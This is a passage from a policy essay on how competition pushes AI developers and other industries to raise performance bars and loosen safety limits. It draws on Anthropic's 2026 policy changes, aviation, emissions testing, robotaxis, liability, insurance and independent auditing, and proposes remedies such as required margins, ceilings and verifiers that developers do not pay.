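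Companies did not always loosen their commitments because of competition. Anthropic said it was testing less often because the three-month schedule left its teams too little time to improve the tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that some original commitments may have been badly calibrated, and that when a company gives no reasons for a change, outsiders can seldom tell whether it has learned something or is backing away from its commitment.

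Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an interview in which an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy adds that the situation it describes had not yet arisen, so Anthropic loosened its limit because it expected competitive pressure, before any rival had taken advantage of a pause.

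The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, security strong enough to resist the most capable states' hackers is now among the industry recommendations. Williams and Freund point out in their GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them, but now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

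Anthropic promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead and cannot yet make a strong safety case, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

Anthropic had already widened the clause about competitors before this. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version required only that a rival be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had always thought that an actual pause was unlikely, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise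 the company would not keep.

They report another reason for the change, which resembles Weitzman's ratchet. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards, so the company had an incentive not to admit it. One such threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its latest model had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. A fixed limit would have started to constrain the company at about that point, though the timing doesn't prove that the old threshold had become inconvenient.

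Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in use, and it made some of its rules stricter. It now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, and since April 2026 an oversight trust has been able to demand an outside review of them. For future systems, though, Anthropic now tolerates more risk, and the new wording of the other two companies' limits is easier to satisfy. Because the companies both write the frameworks and sell the models, these changes support the premise that whoever sets the limit is rewarded for relative performance. They don't show that τ rises, because the frameworks do not set performance bars.

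### Did arms-race reasoning displace safety goals?

Khlaaf and Myers West argue more broadly that the AI industry abandoned a tradition of publicly agreed risk limits. They rely mainly on Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and supported the use of the atomic bomb, but later argued that experts in a democracy should measure risks and let society decide which ones to accept. They say America set demanding nuclear safety limits during its arms race with the Soviet Union, while AI companies now cite a supposed race with China to justify looser ones. They add that looser limits would be self-defeating, because unreliable AI in weapons and infrastructure would give an adversary more to exploit.

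Nuclear history supports Khlaaf and Myers West's fear that rivalry weakens safety, but it undermines their contrast between a responsible nuclear race and an irresponsible AI one. The NRC's safety goals applied to civilian power stations, and it adopted them only in 1986, almost thirty years after the first sizeable American commercial reactor began operating. The weapons programme was the part in a race, and in December 1949 its plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine to test ways of detecting Soviet production, without telling the people who lived nearby.

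"Displaced" is also too strong a word for most of what AI companies have done, since governments had not agreed on a limit for AI. The word would fit better if an air force put a language model into a system that had to meet an established failure rate and accepted a few benchmark scores as evidence, because it would be abandoning an existing standard.

There is good evidence that people in the industry feel the pressure. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Companies have an interest in blaming rivals for their own choices, but employees who ask governments for the means to slow the whole industry down have less to gain from exaggerating. Their request also counts against Khlaaf and Myers West's claim that talk of extreme risks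 is another excuse for speed, because the employees cited those risks as a reason to go slower.

### A company that slowed down

Four months later, Anthropic did so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights before it began, and no safety incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that improve capabilities to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release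 of new advanced models.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated a much smaller effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). Its model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The rest of Anthropic's research continues during the pause, so the company will know more when it starts the training run than it would have known in November.

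Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models' capabilities during its first 14 days. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two results are not independent. Both estimated delays are modest, which Gould and Bostock explain by noting that researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

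Critics, including the mathematician Olle Häggström, found the new measures inadequate. Häggström had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he judged that the measures amounted to slowing to 85.

The fact that Anthropic slowed at all is what matters for the ratchet argument. It tightened its standard while its rivals were close behind, nine months after dropping its implied promise to pause, so a company's written limits and its conduct can evidently move in opposite directions. Anthropic also left some performance unused by training later than it could have, which weakens the premise that nobody with power over the bar gains from slack.

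Amodei describes one such gain. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, rivals compete on safety as well as performance. But he is describing his own company's strategy, and he concedes that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. The delay is limited evidence too, because it shows only that a company will give up two or three days for safety, and nobody yet knows whether it would give up much more.

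### When certifiers compete for customers

Vehicle emissions tests give clearer evidence, because the legal limit is a number and private garages decide whether each car meets it. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. The state restricted test fees, so garages had little chance to compete on price.

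The legal emissions limit did not change, but competition loosened it in practice, because motorists valued a pass more than an accurate test and could take their cars elsewhere. This supports the premise about who feels the reward, although the harmful competition was between certifiers rather than between makers of the product, as in the two-firm model. The study compares places with more and less competition, so other differences between them could explain part of the result, but certifiers did lose customers after failing their cars, which fits the proposed explanation well.

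Credit-rating agencies are in a similar position, since the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the market until a third agency, Fitch, grew quickly from the late 1990s. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011), Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn compared industries where Fitch gained more market share with those where it gained less. They found that where Fitch's share grew more, Moody's and Standard & Poor's gave higher ratings, and those ratings matched the interest rates investors demanded less closely and predicted defaults less well.

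A given credit rating had come to indicate more risk than before, as if a certificate still listed "1 in 1,000" after the true figure had risen. But the cause is disputed. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang re-examined the data in 2015 and attributed much of the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings to unobserved differences between industries, so the evidence from garages is stronger.

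A guaranteed-safe controller should be partly protected from this problem, because a small trusted program can check its proof, and the program doesn't depend on vendors for business. But people still have to judge the world model and the specification. If vendors could choose their assessors, they would probably look for ones who accept optimistic world models, which would make the true probability of a blackout higher even though the proof was still sound.

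### Airlines and the 737 MAX

Competition can also affect safety by reducing the money available for it. Nancy Rose examined 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 in *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990). Airlines with lower profit margins went on to have higher accident rates, and the link was strongest among the smaller airlines. All 35 had to meet the same federal rules, so the official limits did not loosen, but financial pressure seems to have affected how far each airline exceeded the legal minimum.

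Safety can also improve under competition. Flying became far safer after 1978, when the United States let airlines set their own fares and routes. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of death from an airline accident or attack fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. Over the same period, fares fell and airlines filled more of their seats.

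The airline safety record is the best available evidence against the premise that performance bars rise as fast as the best safe performance. Better engines, simulators and warning systems improved safety and lowered costs so quickly that airlines could offer cheaper flights without giving up the safety gains. This doesn't show that competition caused the improvement, and safety might have improved even faster without competition. Airlines also operate under independent accident investigators and regulators who can ground a fleet, oversight that AI developers mostly lack.

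The safest period in those figures includes both crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011, after its rival Airbus had begun selling a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. Airlines wanted similar savings without paying to retrain their pilots in simulators. According to the congressional committee that investigated the crashes, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. This is an example of a rising performance bar, because a new aircraft now had to be one that pilots could switch to cheaply, as well as safe and efficient.

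The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. In both crashes, the software acted on false readings from a single sensor. The FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures never changed. But Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", a category with a limit of about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. It assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and correct the problem. The committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the result as catastrophic.

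Of these cases, the MAX comes closest to the full ratchet argument. A rival's product raised the performance bar τ, and a judgement about severity that no formula could check loosened the acceptable violation probability ε in practice. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's employees, so the company making that judgement was also under competitive pressure. The crashes eventually cost Boeing about $20 billion, but having to bear the cost of an accident is a weak deterrent for a company that does not expect one.

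Safety can improve for decades in a competitive industry, and competition can still cause a disaster where a company has both a commercial reason to make a lenient judgement and the authority to make it.

### Has the bar for automated driving moved?

Self-driving cars are the closest commercial product to the grid controller, since they use neural networks to control machines that can kill people. Their obvious benchmark is human drivers, and official versions of it have become stricter. In 2017 a German government ethics commission asked for a "positive balance of risks", meaning that automated driving should cause less harm than human driving. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 requires safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. This is harder than beating the average for all drivers, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

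In research published in 2022, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, compared its software with a model of an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In reconstructions of fatal collisions, the imaginary driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. Waymo's researchers also reported that, over 56.7 million miles on real roads up to January 2025, its vehicles had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Deaths are harder to compare. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.26 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need nearly 240 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is lower.

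In this case the tolerated risk tightened while companies competed, as one would expect if customers insist on safety as well as capability.

Pressure has appeared instead in how the cars drive. Passengers dislike cars that hesitate, and Tesla programmed some of its cars to roll slowly through stop signs, as many people do. In 2022, after American regulators objected, it recalled nearly 54,000 vehicles to remove the feature. The software in Uber's test cars waited one second after detecting an emergency before braking hard, because false alarms were common. One of these cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators did not blame competition for the delay, but it shows how the demand for a smooth ride can reduce a safety margin that no published limit covers.

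Comparing a self-driving car with a human driver also leaves a specification gap. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A person who had just hit someone would be unlikely to do that, and the incident would barely affect a comparison of average crash rates.

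California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company soon took its driverless cars off the road nationwide while Waymo continued to expand. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing an increasingly competitive market as one reason.

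## Rules that could keep the bar below the maximum

No regulator limits how well a robotaxi or a grid controller may perform. Such a limit would give up useful performance to protect against harms that the safety specification leaves out, so whether regulators should impose one depends on how large those harms are.

### When no rule is needed

There is a respectable case for having no rule. If the specification is sound, a controller that maximizes performance within it does nothing that people have judged unacceptable, so a lower bar only wastes performance. In the first grid example, choosing candidate B over D gives up £50 million a year in savings and avoids about £6 million a year in expected blackout damage. The operator should therefore use D unless it also causes about £44 million a year more harm than B outside the specification.

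The case is strongest for software. Dalrymple and colleagues propose several tasks, including translating a program from one language to another and proving that the new version does the same thing as the old one and lacks certain security flaws. Making the translated program as fast as possible seems to endanger nobody.

Even here, a gap in the specification can do damage. Chip designers spent decades making processors faster without changing programs' results. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that steals secrets by measuring the timing effects of the shortcuts these processors take. The results were still correct, but the specification didn't cover timing.

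So the view has to assume that the specification includes every harm that matters, or at least that the omitted harms don't grow as performance rises. It must also assume that the world model stays accurate in the unusual situations a maximizer steers toward. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover, and where feasible overstate, every effect relevant to the specification, but that doesn't help with effects nobody thought were relevant. Finally, ε has to stay fixed even after operators reach the maximum performance it allows. A robot arm in a locked cage comes close to meeting these conditions, unlike a national grid.

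### Making firms pay for more of the harm

Liability can make it false that nobody with power over the bar gains from slack, because it makes firms pay for harm. In the two-firm model, firms left some slack when they paid for half the harm but none when they paid for a fifth. Unlike the other rules, liability doesn't require anyone to predict a harm, because a court can award damages for one that the specification left out.

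The difficulty arises when a catastrophe would cost more than the firm's assets. With assets of £2 billion, the grid operator would pay at most a fifth of the £10 billion that a blackout costs, so it would still gain from replacing D with the much riskier candidate E if the regulator let it. If the law made it insure a further £3 billion, a fair premium would be £2.5 million a year with D and £60 million with E. That £57.5 million increase alone exceeds the £50 million that E saves.

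This works only if the insurer can tell D from E. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers could, citing cyber insurance. Cyber insurers had little data on attacks, relied on questionnaires, and set most premiums by a client's revenue or industry, so companies that improved their security often paid no less. Some insurers reduced their clients' liability instead of their risk, for example by bringing in lawyers early to keep breach findings out of court. An insurer that priced by revenue would charge the same for D and E, and the operator would again gain from switching.

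An insurer should find a certified controller easier to price than a company's computer security, because the certificate gives a violation probability. But the insurer would still have to judge the world model, and the certificate gives no figure for harm outside the specification.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, wants a narrow mandate that would require a few leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes and forbid them from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so developers would need to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A single mutual would not have to underprice risk to win business.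 Its members would also pay for each other's accidents, so each would have a reason to want the others' bars kept low.

Trout's own analysis gives some reasons for doubt. The largest technology companies could already pay $20 billion, and start-ups probably worry more about falling behind than about a rare disaster. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

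Who is liable also matters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful general-purpose models strictly liable for catastrophes such as 100 deaths, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The bill excludes single-task tools, so it would not cover a network trained only to balance a grid. If the operator adapted a general-purpose model instead, the developer would be liable and the operator, which sets τ, would be exempt. The developer would then have to restrain its customers through its contracts.

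Several proposals would cover losses that ordinary insurance cannot, but the sums are small. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. If five leading developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds would provide only $350 million to $500 million of cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that the rest of the industry share whatever a bankrupt developer could not pay. American reactor owners already share costs similarly under the Price-Anderson Act, which provides about $16 billion. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends that Congress prepare a government backstop on the same model.

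Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, a thousand times the Price-Anderson total. For disasters on that scale, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, in proportion to the risk of the catastrophe that nearly happened. If one near miss in 100 would have become a £10 billion blackout, the grid operator would pay about £100 million for each near miss, which it could afford. This seems the most promising way around the problem that operators can't pay more than their assets, though it gives them a strong reason to hide near misses.

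Strict liability has costs even when firms can pay. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health or other insurance, so customers would pay twice for the same cover through higher prices. Political support is also uneven, and Tech Policy Press reports in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive. Insurance alone is unlikely to fill that gap. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that, without liability rules, it probably won't make companies bear the costs they cause.

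### A required margin

A required margin challenges the premise that the bar rises at least as fast as the constrained maximum, because the bar would have to stay below that maximum by law. Engineers have long used such margins. Aviation rules require a large aircraft's structure to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. NERC, which oversees the reliability of North American grids, uses a default reserve of 15 per cent above expected peak demand for systems that rely mainly on fuel-burning power stations. FAA guidance has long let airlines take off with up to 25 per cent less than the engines' rated thrust when conditions allow. Airlines choose to do this because it makes engines last longer, so running below the maximum can sometimes pay for itself.

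In all these cases somebody can measure the maximum. In 1995, for example, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 until they broke, at 154 per cent of the greatest expected load. No auditor can find the constrained maximum, J*(ε), with a similar test, because it depends on every available policy, including those that vendors keep private.

An auditor can still establish a lower bound on the constrained maximum. In the second set of grid policies, D has a certificate and scores 80 points, so the maximum is at least 80. A controller held to 68 points is therefore at least 15 per cent below the maximum, and further below if there is a better policy the auditor has not found. Errors in measuring performance are more worrying, because a vendor could raise the permitted level by exaggerating the score of a policy it never means to deploy.

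The larger problem is that a constant margin gives less protection as the maximum rises. In the quantilizer example, about 1 in 28 of the human operators' plans reaches 68 points. After policy F raises the maximum to 92, the same 15 per cent margin permits a bar of 78 points, which only about 1 in 420 of those plans reaches. The worst-case multiple of hidden harm therefore rises from 28 to about 420.

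A regulator could avoid this by checking what share of a fixed reference set would qualify. Suppose it keeps 10,000 plans by experienced operators and requires at least 200 of them to perform as well as the controller in use. That would limit the controller to about 70 points, both before and after F's invention. The rule has to apply to the controller's actual performance, because an operator with a low bar can still deploy the highest-scoring policy.

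The weak point is the choice of reference plans. If operators learned from the new tools until their plans averaged 70 points, and the regulator adopted those plans as the new reference, the permitted level would jump to about 90. If the regulator kept the old plans, they would gradually become unfit to run a modern grid.

A cruder check is whether the operator could switch to another developer's controller and still meet its bar. If only one product qualifies, the operator has very little choice, however many points of slack the bar appears to leave. The check is easy to carry out and hard to fake, but controllers from different companies may still exploit the same gap.

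### Ceilings and fixed schedules

A ceiling is an absolute limit on performance, so nobody has to estimate J*(ε) to enforce it. The premise that rivals are rewarded for relative performance no longer holds above the ceiling, because a vendor earns nothing extra by outperforming a competitor there.

A milder rule lets the bar rise only on fixed dates, so an operator can't respond to a neighbour's announcement at the next budget meeting. The operator that always demanded 10 points more than its current system delivered reached an impossible bar in its fourth round. That would take three years with yearly rounds but fifteen with five-yearly rounds, which leaves much more time for someone to invent a policy like F. Britain's energy regulator already sets network companies' revenues for about five years at a time. The companies keep part of what they save during that period, so they have less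 reason to hide improvements than Weitzman's manager had.

The obvious drawback of a ceiling is forgone benefit. Holding the operator to candidate B's savings when D was available would cost £50 million a year, or £250 million over a five-year schedule. If the safer controller also performed better, the ceiling would keep it out of use for no good reason.

Ceilings can do serious harm if they cover performance that protects the public. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. A ceiling should apply to performance that benefits the buyer, such as lower running costs. A public authority should set it, because rivals who agree among themselves to do no better than necessary may be running a cartel.

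Competition may also move to whatever the ceiling does not limit. When the American government controlled air fares, airlines competed by offering more frequent flights and better meals. Vendors that could not compete on savings might promise faster installation and spend less time checking the world model.

### Verifiers that developers do not pay

Having a regulator set τ does little good if the people who check the controller still benefit when it performs well. Garages that tested emissions had this problem, and several American proposals for AI could recreate it.

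The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill. Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five approved verifiers, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court. SB 813, a California bill that failed this year, would have gone further by shielding certified developers from some lawsuits.

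Weil objects that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers, who would depend on them for repeat business. Supporters reply that the government could revoke the licence of a lenient verifier. Weil answers that a government with enough expertise to police verifiers would hardly need them.

That answer seems too strong, because checking a sample of audits takes far fewer experts than carrying out all of them, and there is good evidence that such checks can work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Some plants kept choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely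 that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. But a smokestack reading is much easier to repeat than a judgement about a world model.

Weil would prefer to have insurers as the verifiers, because they lose money when they are wrong. Weil's model is Underwriters Laboratories, which fire insurers backed in 1894 because they needed sound assessments of electrical equipment. But Weil concedes that if a catastrophe is too large for an insurer to cover, the insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For the grid, insurers might be good judges of the risk of local outages, but randomly assigned auditors seem better for a national blackout.

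An independent verifier who only checks the developer's argument may miss the same harms the developer missed. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, recommend that evaluators also review a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. They also recommend that auditors keep investigating after deployment and revoke the certificate if new evidence undermines it. A team preparing a risk case for the grid would have a reason to look for worn transformers and for neighbourhoods that keep losing power.

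Stricter verification can use up slack, just as a tighter ε does. If a lenient verifier passed D but an independent one finds that D's violation probability exceeds ε, an operator with a bar of 70 has to use C.

### Certificates that rivals can check

In the two-firm model, both firms gained if both left slack, but neither could safely do it alone. Rivals might be able to leave slack together if they could check each other's certificates for themselves. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for this kind of joint restraint when they draw a comparison with nuclear treaties.

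An agreement to preserve slack would need a second specification that caps performance, for instance by requiring expected savings to stay below 8 per cent. An ordinary safety certificate would not be enough, because operators can meet ε and still leave no slack. A verifier could in principle prove the cap the same way it proves a limit on blackouts.

A firm could still gain by cheating if its rival took long to notice. With the payoffs in the two-firm model, a firm that secretly raises its bar from 1 to 3 gains 11 a year until its rival responds, then loses 8 a year compared with continued restraint. If the rival takes a year to notice, the losses take about another sixteen months to cancel the gain, so cheating still benefits a firm that doesn't look that far ahead. If the rival notices within a month, the losses cancel the gain in six weeks.

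The certificate must also apply to the system that is running. In the revised programme thesis, Ammann lists this as an open problem, along with letting outsiders check a proof without seeing a company's secrets. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might help with secrecy, but Ammann says existing methods need more work before they suit proofs of this size and kind.

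Experience with arms control suggests that getting access for inspections will be as hard as the mathematics. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Missiles are also easier to count than software, which anyone with access can copy in minutes. A rival could check every certificate it received and still never learn about an undeclared system.

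Neighbouring grids can monitor each other more easily than most rivals can, because they share power lines and continuously measure the flows across their borders. If one secretly switched to a more aggressive controller, the others might see the change in their own meter readings. A model that an AI company uses only for its own research leaves far fewer traces for rivals to detect.
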